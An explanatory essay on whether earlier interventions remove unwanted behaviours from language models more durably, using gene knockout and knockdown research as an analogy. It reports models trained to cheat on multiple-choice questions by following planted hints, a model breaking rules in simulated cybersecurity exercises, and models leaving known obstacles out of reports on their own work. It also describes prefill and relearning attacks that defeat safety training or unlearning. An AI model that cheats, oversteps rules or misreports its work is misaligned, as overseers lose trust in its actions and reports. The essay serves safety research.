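# Does deeper intervention make behavioural removal in neural networks more durable?

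## What it means to remove a behaviour from a neural network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which an algorithm adjusts during training. Nobody writes its behaviours line by line, so there is no line of code to delete when the network does something unwanted, such as flattering its user or explaining how to make a weapon. Developers can instead add an instruction to the prompt, alter the network's internal activity while it runs, train it further, or change the data from which it first learns. Many researchers expect interventions made earlier in a network's development to last longer and be harder to undo. Testing that expectation requires distinguishing removal from suppression, because a network that has stopped showing a behaviour may still be capable of it.

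### How a language model is made

Most of the evidence comes from language models, which are networks that produce text. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. It does this through a stack of layers, each of which receives a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes on a changed list. The weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, while the activations depend on the text the model has just read.

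Training starts with pretraining, when the weights begin as random numbers. The model predicts the next token across an enormous collection of text, and after each batch the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the true next token slightly more probable. Most of a model's knowledge comes from this stage. Supervised fine-tuning then continues the same kind of training on a much smaller, more carefully chosen set, typically questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, another program scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers call everything from fine-tuning onwards post-training.

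Real training pipelines have more stages than this. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, covers pretraining, midtraining, long-context extension, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning (training on pairs of better and worse answers) and reinforcement learning, in that order. According to *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), midtraining uses less computation than pretraining but more than post-training, and developers use it to add subject areas or to lengthen the texts a model can handle.

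The training stages differ greatly in size. SmolLM3, a small open model, was trained on 8 trillion tokens in pretraining, 3.2 trillion in midtraining and 37.5 billion unique tokens in post-training, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). Post-training therefore accounts for about 0.3% of the text, although it is the stage at which developers usually try to shape the model's behaviour. Training can also continue after release, since users often fine-tune open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* that unwanted behaviours can emerge or return at any of these stages.

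### Where the four interventions act

A prompt is text the model reads before it answers. An instruction in the prompt, such as "do not flatter the user", changes the model's activations for that conversation but not its weights. Anyone who controls the prompt can delete the instruction or argue against it.

Activation steering works on the activations directly. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, describe the usual procedure. To steer refusal, for instance, researchers run the model on prompts that bring out refusals and on prompts that do not, average the activations over each set, and subtract one average from the other. Scaled to length one, the difference is a direction d. Adding d to the activations encourages the behaviour. To take the behaviour out, one can replace the activations h at each layer with

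h′ = h − d(dᵀh),

which deletes the part of h that lies along d. Because the operation is linear, developers can also build it permanently into the weights, and then it costs nothing at run time.

Fine-tuning changes a finished model's weights through further training, either on examples of the wanted behaviour or with reinforcement learning that penalises unwanted behaviour. Unlearning is a kind of fine-tuning that trains the model to lose specified knowledge or behaviour while keeping the rest.

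Pretraining interventions change the text a model is initially trained on. Developers can filter out documents on a dangerous subject, or keep the subject and change how it is presented. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses three techniques from earlier work to change the presentation. These techniques rewrite harmful passages to explain why the conduct is unsafe, turn the worst passages into requests followed by refusals, and mark unsafe text with a special tag.

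Some methods fit more than one of these categories. Developers can build steering into a model's weights, which changes the same parameters as fine-tuning but involves no training. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model with a separate input channel for control signals, through which a user can steer the finished model. The channel is created during pretraining but the steering happens when the model is used, so no single point on the scale describes the method well.

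### Three meanings of "deep"

From here on, depth means how early in a model's development an intervention takes place. From shallowest to deepest, the interventions are prompting, steering, fine-tuning and pretraining. Researchers also use the word in two other senses.

Depth can mean position in the stack of layers. In *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026) tried to remove knowledge of high-school chemistry from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They used RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), a common unlearning method that pushes the activations on the target text towards a random direction. They applied it once at layer 30, near the output, which they call deep, and once at layer 2, near the input, which they call shallow. After the layer-30 edit, the model still answered 86% of the English chemistry questions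 correctly, the same as before. The layer-2 edit cut that score to 2%, but it also cut the score on German history and law questions from 58% to 1%, removing knowledge it should have left intact.

*PrivUn* (2026), a study of unlearning private information, uses these terms in nearly the opposite way. In that paper, "shallow forgetting" occurs when an unlearning method mainly changes the layers near the output and the information remains in earlier layers. An edit that Li and colleagues call deep would count as a cause of shallow forgetting in *PrivUn*.

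"Deeper" can also refer to how far into a response the training has an effect. Qi and colleagues found in earlier work that standard safety training often concentrates its effect on the first few tokens. The model learns to open with a refusal, so an attacker who supplies a compliant opening can get the rest of the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training had suppressed unsafe text at each position in a response. Between positions 20 and 100, the average score was 3.3 for a standard method and 9.0 for one that presented its training examples in stages. The staged method acts deep in the response but is applied late in the model's development. The same is true of the method that He and colleagues propose, which starts the model partway through a bad answer and rewards it for recovering. Evidence that "deeper" training of this kind resists attack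 may therefore be irrelevant to whether pretraining works better than fine-tuning.

### Suppression and removal

Removing a behaviour from a neural network means eliminating the structure that produces it, so that restoring the behaviour takes about as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it. A behaviour that stops appearing while this structure remains is only suppressed. Geneticists similarly distinguish knockout, which disables a gene, from knockdown, which reduces the gene's product but leaves the gene intact.

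This definition of removal refers to the effort needed to restore a behaviour because inspecting a model rarely shows whether the behaviour is gone. Models don't store knowledge in separate entries as databases do, and Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) stress in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that no one can cleanly locate a piece of information in the weights and delete it. They use "removal" more narrowly, to mean training a new model on data that excludes the offending items. This guarantees that the items are absent from the training data, but not that the model can't produce similar outputs. A model that never saw a copyrighted picture of Spiderman might still draw a recognisable Spiderman by generalising from the rest of its training data. Withholding data is therefore one way to attempt removal in the sense used here, and a test is needed to find out whether it worked.

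A method designed to remove knowledge may only suppress it. *SoK*, a survey of unlearning for language models (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), sorts methods by whether they are meant to remove knowledge or only to keep it out of the output. Gradient ascent, which runs the training procedure in reverse on the unwanted text, is meant to remove knowledge. However, the survey reports growing evidence that such methods often work by suppression.

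If a model no longer shows a behaviour on 200 questions that used to bring it out, an evaluator knows only that the model's outputs on those questions have changed. The model may have lost whatever produced the behaviour, or it may have kept all of it and acquired a late step that diverts the answer. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) offers some evidence for the second possibility. It compares a model's activations on the same input before and after unlearning and finds that they are very similar through the first two-thirds of the layers and diverge sharply only near the end. The paper concludes that the encoding of the knowledge stayed largely intact. Similar activations do not prove that the model could still use the knowledge, but they make it unlikely that unlearning simply erased it.

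A behaviour can also become rare because the intervention damaged the model. He and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint to a wrong option, then tried several ways to stop it. After one of these, gradient ascent, the model followed the hint on only 0.6% of the relevant questions, but its accuracy on questions with a hint was only 0.7%, so it was hardly answering them.

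To separate these cases, researchers use a relearning test: they train the treated model on data related to the missing behaviour and measure how fast the behaviour returns. A fast return suggests suppression. Because a model can also learn a behaviour it never had, researchers compare the speed with that of a never-trained control, a model that never saw the data that teaches the behaviour. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) calls this control an oracle model. In one of the paper's experiments, the original model was trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and the oracle, with the same architecture, only on the English. The researchers then trained the original to imitate the oracle until their outputs were almost indistinguishable. The original still relearned Korean much faster than the oracle learned it, so the two models differed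 in what they had retained.

### Capabilities and dispositions

A capability is something a model knows or can do, such as speak Korean, whether or not it normally shows it. A disposition is something a model tends to do in a given situation, such as flatter people. A developer who wants a model to know nothing about nerve agents wants to remove a capability, and training the model to refuse questions about them changes only a disposition. A developer who wants a model to stop flattering people has no reason to destroy its understanding of flattery, which the model may need in order to notice flattery and avoid it. Sam and colleagues' rewriting technique follows this reasoning by keeping the information in a harmful passage while discouraging acting on it.

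It is easier to build a control model that was never trained on the target when the target is a capability, such as knowing Korean, than when it is a tendency, such as flattery. Researchers can leave Korean out of a training set, but flattery is so common in ordinary human writing that a model that never saw any would differ from its counterpart in many other ways.

Dispositions also seldom start from zero. Before it was trained to cheat, GPT-OSS-20B, a larger model in the experiments of He and colleagues, switched from a right answer to the hinted wrong one on 26.1% of the relevant questions. Training raised the rate to 70.3%. Five of the six countermeasures then brought it below 10%, far below where it began. A model in that condition has learned to disregard hints rather than returned to its state before the training. A claim to have removed a disposition therefore has to name the state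 to which the model is supposed to have returned, and a rate of zero is often the wrong choice.

### Measuring persistence and recovery cost

Persistence is how much of an intervention's effect survives later use or ordinary further training. Glass and colleagues measure it with a preservation score. In terms of how often the behaviour occurs,

P = (rate before intervention − rate after further training) / (rate before intervention − rate just after intervention).

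The denominator is the intervention's initial effect, and the numerator is how much of that effect remains. In an invented example, a model flatters users in 80% of test conversations, and an intervention reduces this to 5%. The buyer then trains the model on customer-service transcripts, and the rate rises to 45%. The initial drop was 75 percentage points, of which 35 remain, so P = 35/75 ≈ 0.47. A score of 1 would mean that the whole effect survived, and 0 that none of it did.

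The score can mislead when the first effect was small. If a weaker intervention had lowered the invented flattery rate from 80% to 70%, and further training had raised it to 71%, P would be 0.9. The removal would look far more durable than one that scored 0.47, but the model would flatter people much more often. A small first effect also means that a small later change can shift the score a lot. Glass and colleagues steered Qwen3-14B towards brevity, which shortened its answers from 30.8 tokens to 17.1. Fine-tuning lengthened them again to 26.8, a change of about ten tokens, and the score fell to 0.29. Reports should always give the raw figures alongside P.

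P can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. It is above 1 if later training strengthens the effect, and below 0 if later training carries the behaviour past its original level. In the same study, steering lowered the refusal rate of a model called SOLAR-10.7B from 0.60 to 0.04, and fine-tuning then raised it to 0.62, so P was −0.04. Some of the steering may have survived despite the negative score, because the same fine-tuning raised the refusal rate of an unsteered copy to 0.79. Interpreting P therefore requires a comparison with an untreated model that goes through the same later training.

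Recovery cost is the data, training steps or compute that someone needs to bring a behaviour back to a stated level. Unlike persistence, it involves further training that aims to restore the behaviour. He and colleagues test persistence by training each treated model on 6,000 reasoning examples unrelated to the misconduct, and recovery cost by separately training it on the data that originally taught the misconduct. An intervention can do well in the first test and badly in the second.

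The natural way to express recovery cost is as a ratio:

recovery ratio = cost of restoring the behaviour in the treated model / cost of teaching it to the never-trained control.

If 200 examples bring flattery back to 80% in the invented case and the control needs 4,000, the ratio is 0.05, and the intervention was almost entirely suppression. Removal should give a ratio near 1. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes a similar, earlier measure called the Anamnesis Index, which is based on the time a model takes to come within a set margin of its original accuracy on the forgotten data. Values near 1 indicate effective unlearning, and values far below 1 suggest that information remains.

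The ratio depends on how hard the tester tries. Lee and colleagues run their relearning attacks at several learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and count only the most successful, because a badly chosen rate would make any model look resistant. General damage can also make a model look resistant, since a broken model may relearn slowly for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. A never-trained control usually requires pretraining a second model, and Bogen and colleagues describe retraining from scratch as often prohibitively expensive at the scale of today's largest models.

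### The hypothesis and the conditions of a fair test

In these terms, the hypothesis is that deeper interventions have higher preservation scores and higher recovery ratios. One reason to expect this is that pretraining supplies almost all of the text a model learns from, and Castillo and colleagues argue that behaviour which depends on a small amount of training at the end is easy to override. Another is that if a model never learned a behaviour, there is nothing to uncover. However, Sam and colleagues note that very early interventions might impair a model before it has learned basic linguistic structure. Heavy filtering may also backfire, since a model that does not understand harmful material could be more willing to comply with harmful requests.

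A fair comparison between depths has to keep other things equal, starting with the target behaviour. Pretraining studies often withhold knowledge, while steering studies often change style or refusal, and behaviours differ in how readily they return. When Glass and colleagues put steered models through the same fine-tuning, the average preservation score was 0.31 for suppressed refusal and 0.73 for brevity. Because behaviours can differ this much at a single depth, someone comparing steered refusal with filtered chemistry could easily mistake a difference between behaviours for an effect of depth.

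The interventions should also match in initial strength, as the invented 80%-to-70% case illustrates, and in the compute they use. He and colleagues gave their main methods the same number of prompts and weight updates, which is feasible when all the methods are forms of fine-tuning. Sam and colleagues kept their data sources and techniques fixed and varied only the starting point, which came after 0%, 20% or 60% of a 600-billion-token pretraining run. But a later start meant fewer total tokens of safety material, so the timing and the amount changed together. Exact matching is impossible across the whole scale because a prompt uses no training compute, so a study can at most report how much compute each intervention used.

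The later training must also be the same for every model, in both content and amount. Steering against refusal lost 69% of its effect after training on a dataset containing only about 0.1% refusals, but 2% after reinforcement learning on other data. Glass and colleagues caution that the two procedures differed in too many ways to attribute the gap to the training method.

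## What gene knockdown and knockout experiments show about removal

Geneticists can make a matched comparison that is hard to arrange with neural networks. Within one species, they can disable a gene in some animals (knockout) and only block the same gene's product in others (knockdown). Disabling the gene is the deeper intervention, but it often does less harm, and some animals without a working copy of a gene show no visible defect. Geneticists' explanations for this, and the controls they use to choose between them, suggest what to ask of anyone who claims to have removed a behaviour from a network.

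### How the two methods work

Most genes carry the instructions for a protein. The cell copies the gene's DNA into RNA, cuts out the parts that do not code for protein, and joins the remaining pieces, called exons, into a messenger RNA (mRNA). Ribosomes then read the mRNA three letters at a time and assemble the protein until they reach a three-letter stop signal, called a stop codon.

Researchers often make knockouts with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. When the cell repairs the cut, it tends to add or lose a few DNA letters. Unless the number of letters is a multiple of three, ribosomes misread everything after the cut and usually soon reach a stop codon too early. The change is in the DNA, so every descendant of the cell inherits it.

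Knockdown in zebrafish usually relies on morpholinos, short synthetic molecules that bind to a chosen mRNA. Researchers inject them into embryos of two to four cells, where they generally stop ribosomes from reading that mRNA, according to *Acute multi-sgRNA knockdown of KEOPS complex genes reproduces the microcephaly phenotype*. Another method, RNA interference, makes the cell destroy the mRNA. Guidi, Velayos-Baeza and colleagues (2018), in *The neuronal migration hypothesis of dyslexia*, describe its use in the developing rat brain, where control animals receive an interfering RNA that matches no gene, so that researchers can see the effects of the procedure itself. With either method, the cell keeps copying the gene into mRNA, so the knockdown lasts only as long as the reagent does.

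### A knockout that triggered its own compensation

The zebrafish gene egfl7 helps build the walls of blood vessels. Knocking it down causes severe vessel defects, but most fish with a disabled egfl7 gene look normal. *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns* (Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues, 2015) offered an explanation.

The researchers first checked whether the knockdown reagent was simply toxic by injecting it into larvae that already lacked a working egfl7. According to Medical Xpress' *Loss of a gene can be compensated by another gene* (2015), a release from the Max Planck Society, these larvae developed almost normally, whereas a toxic reagent would have harmed them too. The researchers then compared RNA and proteins across the groups and found that the mutants, but not the knockdown fish, made more of the emilins, proteins that, like egfl7's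 product, belong to the material around cells. Finally, they supplied emilin to knockdown fish, whose vessels then formed almost normally. Disabling the gene had therefore raised the output of a substitute for its product.

*Genetic compensation triggered by actin mutation prevents the muscle damage* describes a later, similar case in zebrafish, where mutating the muscle gene actc1b triggers compensation but knocking it down does not. *Genetic compensation* (El-Brolosy and Stainier, 2017), a review from the laboratory that did the egfl7 work, collects older examples from mice. Mice with a mutated dystrophin gene do not develop severe muscular dystrophy, apparently because they make more of a related protein, utrophin. Utrophin does not rise when researchers only knock dystrophin down.

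### The rival explanation, and a control that tests it

Knockdown and knockout of the same gene often give different results. Kok, Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Reverse genetic screening reveals poor correlation between morpholino-induced and mutant phenotypes*, mutated more than 20 zebrafish genes and found that only a small proportion of the mutations harmed embryos. For ten of the genes, the mutants lacked defects that earlier papers had reported after knockdown. According to the KEOPS paper, about 80% of knockdown defects are missing from the mutants.

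Compensation could explain this, but so could faulty knockdowns. A morpholino may bind to the wrong mRNA or poison the embryo, causing a defect unrelated to the target gene. Law and Sargent (2014), in *The Serine-Threonine Protein Kinase PAK4 Is Dispensable in Zebrafish*, overturned their own earlier work, in which knocking down the gene pak4 had produced defects. That result had passed the usual check, in which adding the gene's RNA back repairs the damage. Yet when they disabled the gene itself, the fish grew up normal and fertile. They looked for other explanations, including a duplicate gene, and concluded that the defects came from the knockdown method rather than the loss of pak4.

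A knockout animal may also look healthy because the knockout was incomplete. Cunningham, Bellipanni and colleagues (2020) point out in *Deletion of morpholino binding sites (DeMOBS) to assess specificity of morphant phenotypes* that a mutated gene may still yield some working protein, for example because the cell starts reading the mRNA further along.

Rossi and colleagues' experiment on egfl7 distinguishes between the first two explanations. They applied the knockdown to animals that already lacked the gene. If the defect comes from losing the gene's product, the knockdown has nothing left to act on, and an animal that has compensated for the loss should stay healthy. An off-target effect should appear whether or not the gene is there.

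Scanlan and Robin (2024), in *Genetic characterization of candidate ecdysteroid kinases in Drosophila melanogaster*, ran this control on a fruit-fly gene, pkm. Flies without pkm survived normally, while strong knockdown killed many before adulthood. The knockdown did about as much harm to flies without the gene as to flies with it. If compensation had been protecting the mutants, knockdown flies should have survived far more often when they lacked pkm. In two separately bred lines without pkm, the odds that a surviving adult was a knockdown fly were 1.67 and 1.02 times the odds among flies with the gene. Neither ratio differed reliably from 1. Scanlan and Robin conclude that the deaths were off-target effects. They are probably right, but the interval around the first ratio ran from 0.94 to 3.0, so partial protection remains possible.

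The same control gave the opposite result for slc25a46, a gene whose loss causes nerve disease in people. Buglo, Sarmiento and colleagues (2020), in *Genetic compensation in a stable slc25a46 mutant zebrafish*, injected CRISPR into embryos and found disrupted motor nerves in those same fish. Descendants that inherited a disabled gene had normal nerves. A knockdown that disrupted the nerves of ordinary fish did not harm these mutants, which suggests that they really were compensating for the lost gene. CRISPR had altered the DNA in both groups, so the depth of the intervention cannot explain the difference. Buglo and colleagues note that natural selection could have favoured fish with helpful variants of other genes during the several generations of breeding that produced the descendants.

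Cunningham and colleagues devised a related control that leaves the gene working. They alter only the morpholino's binding site, which lies in a part of the gene that does not code for protein. If the morpholino still causes the defect, it must be acting somewhere else.

### How a disabled gene can raise the output of other genes

In several of these cases, the mutation itself seems to have triggered the response, rather than the loss of the protein. Geneticists call this kind of change in other genes' RNA output transcriptional adaptation. In mouse cells with a mutated gene for β-actin, a protein of the cell's skeleton, the related gene for γ-actin becomes more active. According to El-Brolosy and Stainier, the γ-actin gene stays more active even when researchers restore β-actin, so the missing protein cannot be the trigger.

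The leading explanation is that the mutant gene's defective mRNA is the trigger. *Exon-dependent transcriptional adaptation* (Fernandez-Abascal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes how a cell recognises this mRNA. When the cell joins two exons, it leaves a cluster of proteins, the exon-junction complex, on the mRNA. The first ribosome to read the mRNA knocks these clusters off as it passes. A premature stop codon halts the ribosome early, so any clusters further along stay in place and recruit proteins that destroy the mRNA, a process called nonsense-mediated decay.

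Researchers have two main proposals for the next step. In one, fragments of the destroyed mRNA become small RNAs, return to the nucleus with proteins attached, and change how DNA is packaged around other genes, so that the cell copies those genes more or less often. In the other, the mRNA with the premature stop codon interacts with COMPASS, a group of proteins that chemically marks DNA packaging, and the marks cause the cell to copy related genes more often. The 2024 review *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox* reports that Upf3b, one of the decay proteins, interacts with parts of COMPASS, which would link the decay machinery to the second proposal too.

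If defective mRNA triggers compensation, a mutant that makes none should not compensate. Max Planck PhDnet's *Nature favours Nonsense* (2019), written by members of the research team, reports a test of this on the zebrafish gene egfl7. A mutant that made no defective mRNA did not compensate and had strong blood vessel defects, even though the gene was just as thoroughly disabled in the healthy-looking mutants.

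Fernandez-Abascal and colleagues found a similar pattern in the worm *C. elegans*, using three deletions in clh-1, a gene for a channel that carries chloride into and out of cells.

| Deletion in clh-1 | Premature stop codon | Activity of related genes | Average offspring (normal worms: 250) |
|---|---|---|---|
| qa900 | No | Unchanged | 106 |
| ok658 | Yes | clh-4 doubled | 205 |
| qa901 | Yes | clh-2 and clh-4 fell by more than half | 261 |

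The qa900 worms, which showed no adaptation, also had the most abnormal body shape. Knocking clh-1 down by RNA interference also left the related genes unchanged and altered body shape and brood size. The knockdown and the qa900 deletion thus had similar effects, while different deletions in the same gene had different effects. The brood figures come from only five or six worms per strain. Compensation was partial. All three mutants were equally insensitive to a touch on the nose, and qa901 worms still had an unusually wide body.

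These results count against another early idea, that DNA damage itself is the trigger. El-Brolosy and Stainier pointed out that if it were, every kind of mutation should have the same effect. But qa900, a large deletion, had no effect on the related genes. The RNA mechanism is still unsettled. When Fernandez-Abascal and colleagues silenced a gene that helps make small RNAs, the activity of clh-2 in qa901 worms rose above its normal level instead of falling below it, but the changes in clh-4 remained, so two mechanisms may operate in one animal. Buglo and colleagues found that decay of the mutant mRNA did not drive the compensation in their slc25a46 fish. According to the 2024 review, adaptation can be present in older fish and absent in younger ones with the same mutation.

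### Backups that were there already

Another gene can make up for a loss without any adaptation. Zebrafish have two closely related muscle genes, smyd1a and smyd1b. *On Zebrafish Disease Models and Matters of the Heart* reports that extra smyd1a repairs the muscle disease that follows the loss of smyd1b, but that the loss does not make smyd1a more active. The review calls this "redundancy" and uses "compensation" only for a response to the loss. Redundancy can also be called standing compensation, and a response to the loss can be called induced compensation. Standing compensation is common. El-Brolosy and Stainier report that only about 20% of yeast's protein-coding genes are essential for growth in laboratory conditions.

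Some induced compensation results from the loss of the protein. The protein RPL22 normally limits the activity of a related gene, Rpl22l1. In mice without RPL22, that gene becomes more active, and the animals make proteins normally. A knockdown should also trigger this kind of compensation, and El-Brolosy and Stainier cite a case where it does. Losing either of the enzymes HDAC-1 and HDAC-2 raises the level of the other, whether researchers use knockout or knockdown.

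Comparing the two methods therefore helps to identify the kind of compensation. If the defective mRNA is responsible, the knockout should have milder effects than the knockdown. If a backup was already active, or if the missing protein had been suppressing one, both should have mild effects. Disabling the suspected backup as well gives a more direct test. Scanlan and Robin deleted pkm together with a closely related gene, Wall, and the flies still developed normally, so Wall had not been compensating for the loss of pkm.

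The timing of a loss can matter too. The gene Rb1 restrains cell division. Resting mouse cells that lose it can start dividing again, but resting cells from mice that never had a working copy cannot. El-Brolosy and Stainier attribute this at least partly to a rise in a related protein, p107. The earlier intervention has the smaller effect here, perhaps because compensation had time to develop.

### Why the same mutation harms some animals and not others

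Penetrance is the share of individuals with a given mutation that show its effect, and it is incomplete when that share is below 100%. Zebrafish without a working mef2ca gene can grow extra bone near the gill cover, but some develop normally. Two studies of this gene traced one cause of incomplete penetrance.

Sucharov, Ray and colleagues (2019), in *Selective breeding modifies mef2ca mutant incomplete penetrance*, bred one strain of fish from families in which mutants rarely developed an extra bone, and another from families in which they often did. Although the mutation was the same in both strains, the bone appeared in under 1% of mutants in the low-penetrance strain after seven generations and in over 90% in the high-penetrance strain after eight. The laboratory had kept unselected fish for more than ten years without recovering an adult with two mutated copies of the gene, but such fish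 grew up and bred in the low-penetrance strain. Another effect of the mutation, a shortened piece of jaw cartilage, still appeared in every mutant of both strains. A researcher who looked only at the bone in the low-penetrance strain would have concluded that losing mef2ca has no effect.

Sucharov and colleagues tested for induced adaptation, an obvious possibility because this mutation creates a premature stop codon. Blocking nonsense-mediated decay with a drug did not change the penetrance. They also measured the activity of genes related to mef2ca in mutants and their normal siblings. None was more active in mutants of the low-penetrance strain. Two were more active in mutants of the high-penetrance strain, although this would be expected to reduce the mutation's effects.

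Comparing siblings shows what the mutation changes, but it cannot reveal differences between strains that exist before any mutation. Bailon-Zambrano, Sucharov and colleagues (2022), in *Variable paralog expression underlies phenotype variation*, compared the strains and found that many of the related genes were more active in the low-penetrance strain. The activity of these genes also varied among unselected fish with a normal mef2ca, so the breeding had probably concentrated differences already in the population. When the researchers disabled the related genes in mef2ca mutants, the defects became more severe or more variable, depending on the gene. One of these genes, mef2cb, shows no effect when disabled alone. The protection in these fish came from related genes that were already active without the mutation, and its strength varied from fish to fish.

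Other parts of the genetic background also contributed. Sucharov and colleagues reduced penetrance in the high-penetrance strain by disabling a gene in Notch, an opposing signalling pathway. They argue that many influences add up and that the defect appears only when their total passes a threshold.

Chance can push an animal over such a threshold even when its genes and surroundings match those of its siblings. Keseroglu, Zinani and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic gene expression and environmental stressors trigger variable somite segmentation phenotypes*, studied her1 and her7, two genes whose activity rises and falls regularly as the embryo divides its body into segments. At 28°C, 85% of fish without a working her1 had at least one faulty segment boundary, while the rest formed every segment correctly. In fish without her7, failures at consecutive boundaries were almost uncorrelated (0.05),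 and faults on the left side hardly predicted faults on the right. The cells on both sides have the same genes, so random variation in gene activity is the likely cause. In fish whose only working copies of the two genes glowed under the microscope, the peaks of activity before a failed boundary were 40% lower than those before a successful one, which fits a threshold that some cycles reach and others miss.

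Temperature also affected the result, with warmer water partly masking the effect of the her1 mutation. The share of her1 mutants with faulty boundaries rose from 85% at 28°C to 99% at 23°C and 100% at 21°C, while normal fish had no faults at any of these temperatures.

### Yeast that mutates again after losing a gene

The responses described so far can occur within one animal's lifetime and need no new mutation. Over many generations, a population can also acquire further mutations. In *Genome-wide Consequences of Deleting Any Single Gene* (2013), Teng, Dayhoff-Brannigan and colleagues looked for such mutations in a widely shared collection of yeast strains, each lacking one non-essential gene.

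The researchers grew several colonies from each strain, each from a single cell, and exposed them to mild stress. If a strain had stayed uniform, its colonies should have responded alike. According to the Saccharomyces Genome Database's *Gene Knockouts May Not Be So Clean After All* (2013), 105 of 250 randomly chosen deletion strains contained at least one colony that responded differently from the rest. There were no such differences among 26 samples of yeast with no deletion. In *Genome evolution in yeast reveals connections between rare mutations in human cancers* (2014), two members of the team, Teng and Hardwick, traced the differences they tested to second mutations in other genes. They estimate that about 75% of the deletions had led to a second mutation with a strong effect on survival or growth. These effects were hidden under ordinary growing conditions and appeared only when the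 researchers heated the yeast for 20 minutes or cut its supply of amino acids by 30%.

Any population collects random mutations, so the researchers tested whether the deletion had influenced which ones spread. They examined 40 pairs of strains in which different people had independently deleted the same gene. In 26 pairs, both strains had developed the same unusual response to stress, and in 15 of those 26, the second mutations were in the same gene. So many matches would rarely occur by chance, so the missing gene had evidently made some later mutations more advantageous than others.

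Teng and Hardwick conclude that these second-site mutations partly make up for the lost gene. The evidence for selection is stronger than the evidence for repair, because the tests measured survival under heat and growth on poor food, not whether each deleted gene's own function had returned. The original gene was still missing in every strain they checked. If a function did return, it did so by another route, so confirming the deletion would not have revealed it.

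Second mutations can also mislead researchers about what the first one did. *Recurrent background mutations in WHI2 impair proteostasis* describes a yeast strain that lacked the gene ASI1 and broke down a misfolded protein too slowly. The cause was a single missing letter in a different gene, WHI2, and supplying a working WHI2 restored the normal rate. *From beer to breadboards*, a 2024 review of yeast research, therefore recommends remaking a deletion from scratch before trusting a result from the collection.

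### Applying these ideas to neural networks

Each of these ideas except the mutant RNA has a rough counterpart in work on neural networks. The analogy can suggest questions and controls, but results from zebrafish are not evidence about language models.

| Idea from genetics | Nearest counterpart in a network | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Knockdown | A prompt or steering that stops a behaviour while its structure remains | Developers can build steering permanently into the weights, whereas a knockdown leaves the gene unchanged |
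| Knockout | Eliminating the structure, or withholding the data that would create it | A gene has a known location; a behaviour usually has no single one |
| Incomplete penetrance | An intervention that works only on some inputs, in some contexts or in some training runs | The fish are separate individuals, while many tests of a network use one set of weights |
| Random variation with a threshold | A behaviour that appears in only some of the answers to one prompt | The randomness comes mainly from how the program picks each token |
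| Standing compensation | A backup pathway that already exists when researchers ablate (switch off) a part | Pathways overlap, so it may be unclear which one is the backup |
| Induced compensation | Another part of the network takes on the function during later training | A cell responds by itself, but weights change only if someone trains the network |
| Transcriptional adaptation | None | A network makes no RNA copies of its parts |
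| Second-site mutations | Further training restores a behaviour through different weights | Mutations arise at random and selection favours some; training adjusts weights directly towards a goal |
| Knockdown in an animal without the gene | Applying the same prompt or steering to a model that never learned the behaviour | A steering direction from one model may have a different effect in another |

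The largest difference is that a network's weights do not change while people use it. A fish embryo can raise the output of a substitute gene on its own within its first days of life. A deployed model can respond to the loss of a part only through its activations, and ablation experiments on backup pathways examine this response. Any slower compensation requires someone to retrain the model. The yeast strains are the closest biological case to relearning because they too went through a long period of further change after the deletion. But nobody was trying to restore the lost function, so the yeast experiments resemble a test of persistence more than a measurement of how much effort recovery takes.

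A knockout also targets a specific gene, so researchers can sequence egfl7 and confirm that they have disabled it, even if the blood vessels look normal. A behaviour such as flattery is rarely tied to one unit of a network, and the same units may contribute to many other behaviours. Researchers therefore usually can't confirm its removal directly and have to judge it by how hard the behaviour is to recover.

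Zebrafish with a disabled egfl7 gene compensated because the gene still produced mutant RNA that affected other genes. Setting some of a network's weights to zero leaves no counterpart to that RNA. The zebrafish result therefore gives no reason to expect that deleting part of a network would cause more compensation than steering it.

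## Experiments with prompts and activation steering

Deleting an instruction or switching off run-time steering restores the original model exactly. These methods can therefore suppress a behaviour but not remove it, and experiments measure how strong the suppression is and how long it lasts while the intervention stays in place. If developers write the steering into the weights, its durability also depends on later training.

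### How much an instruction can change

In simulated cybersecurity exercises whose rules forbade certain actions, such as going online, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra broke the rules in 60 of 499 runs (12%). After researchers rewrote the rules to forbid those actions more explicitly, it broke them in 2 of 500 (0.4%), according to the software company MindStudio. The higher figure comes from an earlier version of the test, so other details may have changed too.

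Developers also use instructions to correct faults in finished products. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released in November 2026, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their own work. For example, a report might not mention that a missing file had stopped part of the job. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, lists this among the highlights of the system card, the safety report that OpenAI publishes with a new model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. Outside Codex, a developer who uses the same models without those instructions gets the original tendency.

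Deleting an instruction brings the suppressed behaviour back without any training. A new conversation without the instruction has the same weights and the same kind of input as before the instruction was written, so the behaviour should return at its old rate. Deleting the instruction partway through a conversation may take longer to have its full effect. Zhu and Zhu (2026) point out in *One Token Can Be Enough* that the text a model generates becomes part of its context and shapes what it generates next. Answers written under the instruction would therefore still influence the model after the deletion.

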